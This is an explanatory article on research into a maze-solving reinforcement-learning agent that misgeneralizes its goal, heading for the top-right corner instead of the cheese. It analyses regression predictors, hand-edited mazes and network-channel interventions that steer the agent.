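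But some runs in normal mazes end at neither target. The clearest example is seed 0, where the cheese is on the left side of the maze. If the mouse is near the cheese, it goes there. Otherwise it follows the path towards the top right but stops on the right-hand side, far below the 5×5 block where the cheese appeared in training. Turner, who supervised the project, gives seeds 2 and 22 as further examples. The researchers had expected to find a corner goal and a cheese goal, and at first dismissed mazes like seed 0 as exceptions. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the agent's goals were richer than those two.

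A mouse can get stuck like this if the policy strongly favours staying on one square, or if the arrows on two neighbouring squares point at each other. It stays stuck until it samples a less likely move, because the network's output doesn't depend on how long the mouse has been stuck.

The 28.6% of runs that missed the cheese, about 1,500, therefore can't all be counted as trips to the corner. Some of these mice presumably reached the corner. Others may have settled somewhere else, as in seed 0, or headed for the cheese without reaching it. Even the move at the decision square doesn't show whether a mouse was heading for the corner, because the branch that leads there may also lead to the place where the mouse gets stuck.

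Mini and colleagues don't report how many runs fall into each group. The game doesn't record visits to the corner, so counting them would require an extra rule. The rule would have to specify whether the mouse must reach the exact corner square or just the 5×5 block, and whether it must end the run there or only pass through. The statistical analysis avoids these decisions by measuring only whether the mouse reached the cheese. A maze feature that makes the mouse less likely to reach the cheese may send it to the corner, or may leave it stranded along the way.

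## Which features of a maze predict the choice

The 5×5 agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of mazes, so always predicting that it will reach the cheese is correct 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues found that three distances, all measurable before the agent moves, are enough to predict the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes. The most informative is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner.

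After watching videos of the agent, Peli expected the mouse to reach the cheese more often when the two were close together, or when either was close to the top right. Peli suspected that the agent had generalized loosely from the short, near-corner approaches that training rewarded, so its cheese-seeking would fade gradually as mazes became less like the training mazes.

### Eleven ways to measure closeness

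The distance between two squares can mean the straight-line distance or the number of steps along the path, and the two can differ greatly. If the cheese is in the next corridor, behind one wall, it is only two squares away in a straight line, but the mouse may need dozens of steps to reach it. "The top right" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the corner square or the whole 5×5 block.

Mini and colleagues measured how far the cheese was from the corner square, the 5×5 block and the decision square, and how far the decision square was from the corner square and the block. They measured each of these five distances both in steps and in a straight line, which gave ten features.

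The eleventh feature was the norm of the cheese's coordinates, √(*x*² + *y*²), where *x* and *y* are the cheese's position on the 25×25 grid, counted from the bottom left. Peli added it as a minimal measure of how close the cheese was to the top right. Unlike the distance to the corner, the norm does not depend on where the maze ends. It might reveal a simple preference for cheese that was high up and far to the right in the image.

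The norm is a crude test of that idea, however. Cheese in the bottom-right corner of a full-sized maze has a norm of 24. Cheese six squares below the top-right corner of a 17×17 maze has almost the same norm, 24.4, although it is a quarter as far from its maze's top-right corner and much higher in the image.

### From distances to a prediction

Logistic regression is a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a set of measurements. It first combines the measurements into a score,

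$$z = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k,$$

where each *x* is a feature of the maze and each *b* is a number that the method has to find. The number multiplying a feature is its coefficient, and *b*₀, which belongs to no feature, is the intercept. An S-shaped curve then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of −2 gives 12%. If a feature has a negative coefficient, the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese in mazes where that feature is larger.

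Coefficients are easiest to interpret by their effect on the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Adding one unit to a feature multiplies the odds by *e* raised to the power of its coefficient, so with a coefficient of −1, each extra unit cuts the odds to about 37% of what they were. The effect on the probability depends on the starting point. The same cut lowers a 50% chance to 27%, but a 99% chance only to 97%.

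To find the coefficients, the method looks for the values that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. With many features and a limited number of mazes, it can fit patterns that arose by chance. Mini and colleagues discouraged this with an L1 penalty, which changes the quantity to be maximized to

$$\log L(b) - \lambda\left(|b_1| + |b_2| + \dots + |b_k|\right),$$

where *L*(*b*) is the probability of the recorded outcomes given the coefficients and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A coefficient now has to improve the fit by enough to pay for its own size. The penalty pulls all the coefficients towards zero and can set those of weak features to exactly zero. scikit-learn's *L1 Penalty and Sparsity in Logistic Regression* compares how many zeros this penalty and two alternatives produce.

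The researchers fitted each model on a random 80% of the mazes and tested it on the remaining 20%, then repeated this with new random splits and averaged the results. They counted a prediction as "cheese" if the model gave the mouse more than a 50% chance of reaching the cheese. A model's accuracy is the share of test mazes it predicted correctly. Always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so a feature is useful only if it beats that figure.

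### One feature at a time

Mini and colleagues first tested each of the eleven features in its own model. Six of these models beat the baseline, and all six had negative coefficients, so the mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the distance was shorter.

| Distance measured | Accuracy, straight line | Accuracy, steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese to 5×5 block | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Cheese to top-right square | 77.3% | 73.2% |
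| Cheese to decision square | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Decision square to top-right square | 71.2% | 70.9% |
| Decision square to 5×5 block | 70.8% | 70.8% |

The norm of the cheese's coordinates, a rough measure of its place in the image, scored 71.3%, also slightly below the baseline. The cheese's distance from the corner of its own maze predicts the outcome better than the norm does. This is some evidence that the agent responds to the layout of the maze, but the norm is too crude to rule out an influence of screen position.

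Only distances to the cheese help predict the mouse's choice. The distance from the decision square to the corner predicts nothing by itself, whichever way it is measured. Peli had expected the mouse to be more likely to go for the cheese if it was already near the top right when the paths to the cheese and the corner split. If that tendency exists, it is too weak to improve the predictions.

A feature can have a real effect without improving accuracy, though. If the mouse reached the cheese in 80% of mazes where the decision square was near the corner and in 60% of mazes where it was far away, "cheese" would still be the better prediction in both groups, so the model would predict it in every maze and score no better than the baseline. A feature improves accuracy only if it identifies some mazes where the mouse will probably miss the cheese, as the cheese's distance to the corner does.

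In every row of the table, straight-line distance predicts the choice at least as well as step distance. The difference is about four percentage points for the cheese's distance to the corner or the block, but less than one point for its distance to the decision square. It makes sense that steps matter less for the corner and the block, because the mouse often has no reason to walk from the cheese to the corner. It reaches the corner by turning away from the cheese, and reaching the cheese ends the episode.

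### The three-feature model

Mini and colleagues then combined features. Many features overlap heavily, which makes the results of large combinations hard to interpret. For their main model, they therefore kept only the three features whose coefficients stayed negative when they varied the mazes and the set of features.

| Feature | Coefficient | Effect of one extra unit on the odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
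| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −1.405 | Multiplied by 0.25 |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | −0.577 | Multiplied by 0.56 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | Multiplied by 0.60 |
| Intercept | 1.355 | None |

Always predicting "cheese" would produce 286 errors in 1,000 mazes. The three-feature model makes 176, about 38% fewer. A model with all six useful features is only a little better, with 159 errors (84.1% accuracy).

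Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because chance affects every run. If the mouse has a 70% chance of reaching the cheese in a maze, even an observer who knows this will be wrong in 30% of runs. With one run per maze, the data don't show how many of the 176 errors come from chance and how many from factors the three distances leave out.

For the same reason, the 82.4% figure is hard to compare with the roughly 90% that Brown and Young achieved for agents choosing between coloured shapes. They put the difference between two objects' scores through the same S-shaped curve, but predicted only which object an agent would reach more often over 100 runs, so most of the luck in single runs averaged out. They also predicted choices from what the objects were, while the maze model uses only positions because the cheese always looks the same.

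### What one unit means

The published accounts of the maze model don't give the units of its distances, but they can't be squares of the maze. All three coefficients are negative, so with distances in squares, the predicted chance of reaching the cheese would be highest when all three distances were zero, at about 80%. It would be less than 1% for cheese five squares from the corner. Such a model couldn't fit an agent that reaches the cheese in 71.4% of mazes, most of which have the cheese at least that far away.

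The researchers presumably standardized each distance feature by subtracting its average from each value and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. Zero then means an average distance, and one unit is one standard deviation. Standardizing is common with penalized models because the penalty on a feature would otherwise depend on its units, as the University of Helsinki's *HDS6 penalized regression* explains.

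The published numbers also fit this reading. If the three distances are standardized and roughly bell-shaped, the model's predictions average about 71% across all mazes, which matches the agent's record. Standardization is still an inference, so the examples below give distances in "units."

In a maze where all three features are zero, the score is just the intercept, 1.355, which gives the mouse an 80% chance of reaching the cheese. Moving the cheese one unit farther from the corner, with the other two distances unchanged, lowers the score to 1.355 − 1.405 = −0.05 and the chance to 49%. Other changes work the same way:

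| Change from the zero point | Score | Chance of reaching the cheese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.355 | 80% |
| Cheese one unit nearer the corner | 2.760 | 94% |
| Cheese one unit farther from the corner | −0.050 | 49% |
| Cheese one unit farther from the decision square, by both measures | 0.262 | 57% |
| All three distances one unit greater | −1.143 | 24% |

Moving the cheese one unit away from the corner lowers the agent's chance of reaching the cheese by 31 percentage points, while moving it one unit closer raises that chance by only 14, because the chance is already high. This asymmetry is why the average chance across all mazes (71%) is lower than the chance in an average maze (80%).

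The fourth row changes both distances from the decision square because they usually rise and fall together. Even combined, they have less effect than the distance to the corner. Mini and colleagues advise against relying on the exact size of the coefficients, which can shift with the choice of features and mazes, and put more weight on the signs. The percentages in the table therefore illustrate how the model works, and the agent's true chances in such mazes could differ somewhat.

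The model also relies on assumptions that fitting it can't test. It adds up the effects of the features, so each extra unit of distance from the corner multiplies the odds by 0.25, whether the cheese is right beside the decision square or far from it. Its curve is always smooth, so Peli's impression that the chance of success changes gradually with distance, rather than jumping at a threshold, needs other evidence.

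### Cheese near the corner and cheese near the start

Monte MacDiarmid, a member of the research team who posts as monte m, plotted the team's raw results from 10,000 mazes to show how often the 5×5 agent found the cheese at each position relative to the top-right corner. One axis shows how far left of the corner the cheese was, and the other shows how far below.

Outside the 5×5 block, success is clearly, but not linearly, related to the cheese's position relative to the corner. MacDiarmid cautions that the map is not direct evidence of a causal effect.

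The map is less precise where mazes are scarce. If the agent's true success rate were 50% in the patch with only 35 mazes, chance could easily produce an observed rate between about 35% and 65%. The broad trend is much more reliable than the colour of any one patch.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a separate study of the same agent, placed the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares, and the mouse found it in 40% of them. The study used this size because the agent hardly ever succeeded in full-sized mazes with the cheese in that corner. The bottom-right corner is 14 squares from the top right in a 15×15 maze and 24 squares away in a full-sized maze. The agent's lower success rate in full-sized mazes is expected from the statistics, although the walk to the cheese is also usually longer in a larger maze.

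Turner and his collaborators published a pair of mazes in which the mouse takes the cheese that is farther from the start and leaves the cheese that is closer. In one, the cheese is on the right-hand side, four steps off the mouse's route to the top right, and the mouse makes the detour to take it. In the other, the cheese is at the bottom left, only two steps from the start, and the mouse leaves it and heads for the top right.

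The cheese the mouse ignored was closer, at two steps instead of four and two squares in a straight line instead of about 2.8. An agent that simply preferred nearby cheese would have been more likely to take it. Of the three features in the model, only the distance to the corner favours the cheese the mouse took. These mazes show that the corner's influence can outweigh a shorter walk, but not how often it does, because the researchers picked them as an illustration.

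The pair also makes it unlikely that the mouse passes up distant cheese only because it gets lost on long routes. The mouse had little chance of getting lost on the way to cheese two steps away, yet it ignored that cheese and set off on a much longer route.

### The same regression for other agents

To see whether these patterns were specific to the 5×5 agent, Mini and colleagues fitted the three-feature model to the agents with training regions from 3×3 to 15×15 squares, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out the *n* = 1 and *n* = 2 agents because these ignore cheese outside the 5×5 block, so there was nothing for the model to predict.

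| Training region (*n*) | Cheese to corner, straight line | Decision square to cheese, steps | Decision square to cheese, straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −1.935 | −0.681 | 0.000 |
| 4 | −1.438 | −0.276 | −0.476 |
| 5 | −1.278 | −0.348 | −0.745 |
| 6 | −1.361 | −1.606 | −0.324 |
| 7 | −1.670 | −1.087 | −0.208 |
| 8 | −1.833 | −0.759 | −0.606 |
| 9 | −1.943 | −0.933 | −0.112 |
| 10 | −2.075 | −1.051 | −0.040 |
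| 11 | −1.212 | −1.102 | 0.000 |
| 12 | −1.732 | −0.860 | 0.000 |
| 13 | −2.286 | −1.002 | −0.045 |
| 14 | −1.394 | −0.743 | 0.150 |
| 15 | −1.726 | −0.663 | −0.402 |

All 13 agents were less likely to reach the cheese when it was far from the corner or many steps from the decision square. Both distances have negative coefficients for every agent, and the cheese's distance to the corner has the largest of the three coefficients for 12 of them.

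The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese has a much less consistent effect. Its coefficient is exactly zero for three agents because of the penalty, within 0.05 of zero for two more, and positive for one. The 5×5 agent has the strongest effect of all 13, so conclusions about this feature drawn from it alone may not apply to the others.

Some of the variation is probably noise. The 5×5 agent's two coefficients for the distance between the decision square and the cheese are −0.348 and −0.745 here, but −0.577 and −0.516 in the larger analysis of 5,239 mazes. The agent is the same, so the difference of about 0.23 in each must come from the choice of mazes and chance in the runs. Both pairs add up to −1.093, and only the split between steps and straight-line distance differs, which suggests that the total is better established than either part.

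The coefficient for the cheese's distance from the corner does not shrink steadily as the training region grows. It is −1.935 for the 3×3 agent and −1.726 for the 15×15 agent, although agents with larger training regions collected more reward when the cheese could be anywhere. This is possible because the coefficient describes how quickly the odds of reaching the cheese fall with distance, while the success rate also depends on the intercept. An agent with a high enough intercept can usually reach even distant cheese and still be less reliable the farther the cheese is from the corner.

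For the agents with large training regions, the coefficient for distance may also reflect whether the cheese was inside the training region. Mini and colleagues removed only the mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5 block, so the 15×15 agent's sample included many cheese positions familiar from training. If that agent succeeded almost everywhere inside its region and much less often outside it, the coefficient would be negative even without a gradual decline. The map for the 5×5 agent is better evidence of a gradual decline, because all of it except the 5×5 block at the corner lies outside that agent's training region.

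## How far the predictors can be read as causes

The three-feature model was Mini and colleagues' second attempt. They first fitted a logistic regression to runs from 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 others. Four distances predicted with 83.3% accuracy whether the 5×5 agent reached the cheese, compared with 69.1% for always predicting "cheese."

| Distance | Coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −2.786 |
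| Decision square to cheese, steps | −1.084 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.623 |
| Decision square to 5×5 block, straight line | +1.326 |

The positive coefficient means that among mazes where the other three distances were the same, the mouse was more likely to reach the cheese if the decision square was farther from the block. The researchers had expected the opposite, because in training the agent nearly always faced this choice close to the corner. The coefficient was negative when they used this distance alone. But removing the distance from the four-feature model made the predictions noticeably worse, and they wrote that they didn't fully understand why.

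One coefficient with an implausible sign casts doubt on the other three, since they all come from the same calculation. A feature can also predict the agent's choice without influencing it. Calling a distance a cause means claiming that changing it alone would change what the agent does.

### Distances that rise and fall together

Dan Braun, a reader of the first analysis, warned in a comment that the coefficients of correlated features are hard to interpret and that even their signs can mislead. He suggested plotting the correlations and checking how much the coefficients changed on a different dataset. The researchers did both and replied that the worry was reasonable, but that the three negative coefficients held up and the positive one was a statistical artefact. Braun found the new analysis reassuring.

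Braun's concern is known as multicollinearity. The step distance and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect proportion. A regression can separate their effects only by using mazes that break this pattern, such as those where the cheese is nearby but the path to it is winding. If the pattern never broke, a model would predict equally well with all the weight on steps, all of it on straight-line distance, or a large negative coefficient on one and a positive coefficient on the other. At 0.886 the data favour some of these splits over others, but only weakly. This would explain why the two coefficients differed between samples of the same agent's runs while their sum stayed the same.

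The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures the problem for each feature:

$$\mathrm{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1-R_j^2},$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of feature *j*'s variation that the other features can predict. A VIF of 1 means there is no overlap. A VIF of 4 means that the variance of the coefficient is four times what it would be without overlap, so its typical error is twice as large. The researchers treat values above 4 as a warning sign.

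| Feature | VIF among three features | VIF among six features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 1.05 | 107.96 |
| Cheese to 5×5 block, straight line | Not included | 107.52 |
| Cheese to 5×5 block, steps | Not included | 8.01 |
| Cheese to top-right square, steps | Not included | 7.88 |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | 4.64 | 5.43 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 4.66 | 5.16 |

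In the three-feature model, the cheese's distance to the corner barely overlaps with the other two features, so its coefficient is about as precise as it would be without them. The two distances from the decision square overlap by about 78%, which slightly more than doubles the uncertainty in each coefficient. In the six-feature model, the distances to the corner square and to the block are almost the same measurement, so the uncertainty in their coefficients is about ten times larger.

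More data would reduce this imprecision, but it would not help if the model omitted something that influences the agent or used the wrong functional form for an influence.

### Why the researchers dropped the fourth factor

In the second analysis, the decision square's distance to the block predicted nothing by itself, so it wasn't among the six features that Peli considered for the final model. When Peli later added the number of steps from the cheese to the corner to the three chosen features, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.1%. The added feature had a coefficient of +1.099, although its coefficient is negative when it is used alone. Adding the decision square's distance to the block as well raised accuracy only to 84.5%. That distance had a coefficient of +1.239, and the coefficient for steps from the cheese to the corner fell to 0.038.

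The layout of the mazes explains why one feature could replace the other. The mazes have no loops, so the path from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square:

$$\text{steps(cheese, corner)} = \text{steps(decision square, cheese)} + \text{steps(decision square, corner)}.$$

In the 7×7 maze described earlier, the cheese is 4 steps from the decision square and the corner is 10, so the cheese and the corner are 14 steps apart. Once a model includes the distance from the decision square to the cheese, the distance from the cheese to the corner adds only the distance from the decision square to the corner. Both added features therefore give the model roughly the distance from the decision square to the top right.

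The positive sign appeared again in new runs and with a different measure of distance, so it is not a fluke of one sample. One reader of the first analysis thought the sign made sense because, if distant cheese attracts the mouse less, a distant corner should too, and the mouse should then choose the cheese more often. Another reader suspected that the feature was compensating for relationships that the model wrongly treated as linear. This is plausible, because the map by monte m shows that success depends non-linearly on the cheese's position.

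Direction may also matter. Suppose the cheese is 10 squares from the corner and the decision square is 4 squares from the cheese, both measured in a straight line. The decision square can then be anywhere from 6 to 14 squares from the corner. At 14, the cheese lies between the decision square and the corner, so approaching the cheese also brings the agent closer to the corner. At 6, the agent has to move away from the corner to get the cheese. An agent that tends to move up and to the right would reach the cheese more often when the distance is 14, and in a regression on distances alone, this would look like an effect of the decision square being farther from the corner.

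Peli set aside features such as the distance between the decision square and the corner for three reasons. They improved predictions only when their signs reversed, their gains didn't add up when combined, and they matched no mechanism that the researchers found intuitive. The last reason is weak, because it is fairly intuitive that a distant corner would attract less. Peli's write-up doesn't describe any experiments that moved the decision square relative to the corner while keeping the other distances the same. The researchers had good reason not to interpret the coefficient for this distance, but they didn't show that the distance has no effect.

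### Testing the other three

Peli refitted the six-feature model on 2,000 random splits of the mazes. Only the three features in the final model reliably kept the negative coefficients they had when used alone. Among the other three, the average coefficient was +0.282 for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the block, +1.142 for the steps from the cheese to the corner, and almost zero for the steps from the cheese to the block.

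These splits are a fairly weak test because they all come from the same runs. Each used 80% of the mazes for fitting, so any two shared about four-fifths of their fitting mazes. Similar results across splits show that no small group of mazes determines the signs, but a bias in the whole sample would appear in every split.

The two published tables of this model differ only in the sign of one coefficient, the one for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. It is −0.523 in Peli's write-up and 0.523 in the later paper by Mini and colleagues. The paper is probably missing a minus sign, since its text lists this feature among the three whose signs never changed, and the coefficient is −0.515 in a closely related model in Peli's write-up.

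The researchers also tested whether the signs depended on which other features were in the model, by fitting models to 200 random subsets of the features. According to Peli's write-up, the two distances from the decision square to the cheese never changed sign, but the cheese's straight-line distance to the corner did a few times. According to the paper, however, none of the three ever changed sign.

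The two accounts may describe different tests. According to the paper, the subsets came from the six predictive features, but six features have only 63 possible subsets, so 200 draws would include many repeats. In their reply to Braun, the researchers mention a "larger set of variables," and the full set of eleven has 2,047 subsets. In either case, a few sign changes for this feature wouldn't be alarming. The distances to the corner and the block are nearly identical measurements, so a model that includes both can have a positive coefficient for one and a larger negative coefficient for the other while still predicting less success for distant cheese.

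The researchers also removed features from the three-feature model to see how much accuracy each one contributed.

| Features in the model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner, straight line | 75.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese, steps | 81.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese, straight line | 81.7% |
| Cheese to corner, straight line, alone | 77.3% |

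Removing the cheese's distance to the corner lowers prediction accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. Removing either measure of the cheese's distance from the decision square lowers it by less than one point, but removing both lowers it by about five. Having some measure of this distance clearly helps, and either one can largely replace the other.

Peli argued that the similar losses support straight-line distance as a real influence. If steps are a real influence and removing them lowers accuracy by only half a point, a loss of 0.7 points shouldn't count against straight-line distance. That is a fair defence, but it is weak evidence that straight-line distance is a separate cause. In a test set of about 1,050 mazes, 0.7 points is roughly seven mazes. And if the effect of steps is real but not linear, including straight-line distance could improve the predictions just by making up for that nonlinearity.

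A second batch of 10,000 runs gave the researchers a more independent test. Most of the results held, including the ranking of the features and the pattern of sign changes. But removing the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese from the three-feature model no longer reduced its accuracy. Peli's write-up calls this surprising and the biggest source of doubt about that feature. The paper says only that its conclusions held in the second dataset.

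### Changing the maze by hand

Regression compares mazes that differ in many ways at once. For example, long paths to the cheese are more common in large mazes, which also have more dead ends and more places where the cheese can be. Any of these differences could affect the agent's behavior and make path length look like the cause.

To get around this, the researchers edited mazes by hand. In one published pair, the cheese, the decision square and the corner are in the same places, so the straight-line distances between them are equal. Only the walls differ, giving the agent a short path to the cheese in one maze and a long path in the other. The agent is far less likely to head for the cheese when the path is long. Peli reports that edits of this kind reliably lowered the probability of moving towards the cheese.

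An edit like this is better evidence of a cause than any of the regressions, because the researchers choose which distance to change and can keep the others fixed. It also avoids the randomness of individual runs. Evaluating the network once on each version of the maze gives its exact probabilities at the decision square, so any difference between them must come from the edit.

Lengthening a path also changes the maze's walls, so the agent may be reacting to a particular corridor or dead end near the decision square rather than to the path's length. Many varied edits with the same result would make this unlikely. Peli describes the team's experience with edits as extensive but not rigorous, and the write-up doesn't say how many mazes they tried, how they chose them or how often an edit failed to have the expected effect.

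Similar edits to the distance between the cheese and the corner also changed how often the agent went for the cheese. Moving the cheese has more side effects than moving walls, since it changes the cheese's position in the image and often its distance from the decision square.

Straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is the hardest of the three to isolate. If a six-step corridor runs straight, the cheese is six squares from the decision square. If the corridor instead goes up two squares, right two and down two, the cheese is still six steps away but only two squares away in a straight line. However, this edit also adds two bends and moves the cheese, which may change its distance to the corner. The team made only a few such edits. The results were mixed, and Peli calls them often suggestive but hard to interpret.

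### Slips on a long path

Path length could cause the agent to miss the cheese more often without affecting what the agent favours at the decision square, because a longer path gives it more chances to make a wrong move.

Suppose an agent always favours the cheese but makes the right move only 98% of the time, and a single wrong move ruins the run. Its chance of completing a path of *n* steps is $0.98^n$:

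$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82, \qquad 0.98^{30} \approx 0.55.$$

This agent reaches the cheese in 82% of runs when it is 10 steps away and in 55% when it is 30 steps away, although its preference is the same at both distances. A logistic regression fitted to these runs would give the number of steps a negative coefficient, as the regression for the real agent does.

The example exaggerates the problem because a real mouse that takes a wrong step usually has time to turn around. Whether it does depends on the policy's preferences at the square where it ends up. In a maze where the cheese attracts the mouse only from close by, one wrong turn could send it back toward the top right.

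The edited mazes avoid this problem because the researchers looked at the probability of the first move towards the cheese. This is a single move at a single square, so later slips can't affect its probability. When a longer path lowers that probability, path length is influencing the choice itself. The regressions use only whether the mouse eventually reached the cheese, so their coefficient for steps may combine a real influence on the choice with the effect of slips, in unknown proportions.

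Mini and colleagues use another measure in a different part of their work that removes the effect of length. For a path of *t* moves, they multiply the probabilities of all the correct moves and take the *t*-th root:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at the *i*-th square. For the agent that is right 98% of the time, this gives 0.98 at any distance. It is less suitable for measuring a choice at a fork, because it averages that choice with all the routine moves around it. If the agent has only a 30% chance of turning towards the cheese at the decision square and a 98% chance of making each later move correctly, the measure is 0.87 for a 10-step path and 0.94 for a 30-step path. The longer path scores higher although the choice at the fork is the same.

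The most direct statistical test would be a regression on the probabilities at the decision square across thousands of mazes. Peli suspected it would show a clearer effect of straight-line distance, but the team didn't run it because collecting the probabilities would have taken substantial extra work.

Slips are a poor explanation for the effect of the cheese's distance to the top-right corner. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so the route to cheese near that corner is usually long and gives it more chances to slip. If slips were the main cause of failure, the mouse would tend to do worse with cheese near the corner, but it does better.

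### Ranking the evidence

The cheese's straight-line distance to the corner has the strongest support as a cause of the agent's behaviour. It contributes by far the most to the predictions and hardly overlaps with the other two features, and the agent's behaviour changed when the researchers altered it. However, one of the researchers doubted that the network uses this exact distance, and a related quantity, such as the cheese's position in the image, could explain part of the effect. A reader found any such effect surprising, because convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere in the image. Mini and colleagues replied that the same reasoning would make it surprising that the agent tends to go to the top right at all.

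The number of steps from the decision square to the cheese has the second-strongest case for being a cause, because the edited mazes show that the agent's first move can change when only the walls do. The statistics alone would not justify this ranking, since removing the step count lowers accuracy slightly less than removing the straight-line distance between the same two squares. A count of how often the first move changes would make the case much stronger.

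The evidence that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is a cause is much weaker than for the first two predictors. Turner had proposed testing for this effect before the project began, so the researchers didn't simply pick it out of eleven features afterwards. But it added nothing in the second batch, the edits gave mixed results, and its coefficient is zero or positive for four of the 13 agents with different training regions. Peli's write-up calls the evidence weak but suggestive and notes that Turner regretted making it a headline result. The later paper is cautious about the effect in an appendix, yet its main text concludes that visual closeness to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it, which is too strong a conclusion for an effect that disappeared in one of two samples.

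## What the network's internals show about cheese and corner

Editing a maze can show what changes the 5×5 agent's choice, but not how its network makes that choice. Mini and colleagues therefore also changed some of the numbers the network computed midway through its calculation, let it finish, and observed how the mouse's moves changed. They did no further training, so any new behaviour came from the network Langosco and colleagues had already trained.

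### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The edits all take place about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of numbers, for a total of 32,768. The grids keep the layout of the image, so a number near the top left of a grid mostly reflects what is near the top left of the image. The image covers 25×25 squares, so each number corresponds to a patch about one and a half squares wide.

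Training leads different channels to respond to different things, without anyone assigning their roles. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) analyzed a maze-trained network that also tended towards the top right, and found features for walls and pathways.

Peli found the first cheese-tracking channel, number 55, while looking through the channels that changed when the team removed the cheese from a maze. Its values are around 0.6 where the cheese is and usually around −0.2 elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese, the high values moved with it. Peli then set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes. The mouse's attraction to the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and nothing else about its behaviour seemed to change.

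The researchers then looked through all 128 channels and picked out ten more whose high values followed the cheese. They chose by eye, without a numerical threshold, so they could easily have missed channels that respond to cheese less visibly. The eleven channels don't all have the same effect. Raising a value in channel 88 affects the mouse much as it does in channel 55, but channel 42 seems to have an effect only in certain parts of the maze.

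### Swapping in values from another maze

A channel could track the cheese without affecting the mouse's moves, or it could affect them through other information it carries, such as the position of nearby walls. Mini and colleagues tested for both possibilities by resampling, which means replacing a channel's values with its values from another maze.

The researchers run the network on maze B and record the eleven cheese-tracking channels. They then run it on maze A, which has different walls, replace those eleven channels with the recorded ones, leave the other 117 unchanged and let the network finish. If the eleven channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is somewhere else in maze B, the mouse in maze A should behave as if its own cheese had moved there.

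Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the other maze's cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% would be close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, so they must also carry some other information. The 40% need not be close to 100%, because even moving the real cheese wouldn't always change the mouse's move. The old and new positions may lie down the same branch, and in some mazes the mouse is heading for the corner anyway.

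In the published examples, the mouse went to the cheese's former spot when the swapped-in values came from a maze with cheese near the top right, but it usually headed for the top right instead when they came from a maze with cheese at the bottom right. The mouse also tends to pass up real cheese that is far from the corner, so the swap seems to reproduce its normal response to cheese.

A second measurement gave weaker results. In 30 mazes, the researchers put the mouse on each open square and calculated how much, on average, the swap changed its move probabilities. As a control, they did the same with eleven channels chosen at random from the other 117.

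| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Swapping the cheese-tracking channels changed the move probabilities over 40% more when the other maze's cheese was in a random place than when it was in the same place. The control channels showed no such increase, as the hypothesis predicts. But the hypothesis also predicts that swapping the cheese-tracking channels will have almost no effect when the cheese is in the same place, and it changed the probabilities more than swapping the control channels did. The researchers suspected that they had picked channels that influence the moves unusually strongly in general, and a comparison of two single channels fits this. Swapping channel 55 changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place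 and 0.31% with it elsewhere, while swapping channel 52, chosen at random, changed them by 0.06% in both cases.

All these percentages are small partly because the average counts every square equally. In a maze with 300 open squares, reversing the mouse's decision at the one fork that matters would change the average by only a third of a percentage point. One reader of Mini and colleagues suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse would be there. Counting the changed moves at decision squares avoids the problem more simply and gives better evidence about the choice between cheese and corner.

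### Steering the mouse with a single value

If the position of the high values in channel 55 attracts the mouse, creating a high value somewhere else should attract it there. The researchers set one number in the channel to +5.5, about nine times the channel's usual peak, and left the layer's other 32,767 numbers unchanged. They chose that size after trying several in one maze. The mouse often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited number and ignored the real cheese.

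The edit worked about as well with the rest of the channel set to a uniform −0.2, so the pattern of its negative values seems to matter little. The mouse also still navigated competently. If the network had used the cheese's position to work out where the top right was, a false cheese signal might have disrupted its route-finding altogether.

The edit reliably sent the mouse to targets in the upper right but was less reliable elsewhere, and in one of three randomly chosen mazes it didn't work at all. For the largest mazes, one researcher guessed, without running the numbers, that editing about eleven values would send the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time.

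Mini and colleagues measured the effect of these edits with the path probability described earlier, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along a path. They removed the cheese from each maze, targeted every open square in turn, and averaged the scores. In mazes of 13×13 squares, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647, and setting one value to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels gave 0.695. These scores are averages per move, so on a path of ten moves, a score of 0.695 means a 2.6% chance of making every move correctly at the first attempt, and 0.647 means 1.3%. The mouse's real chance of reaching the target is higher, because it can turn back after a wrong move.

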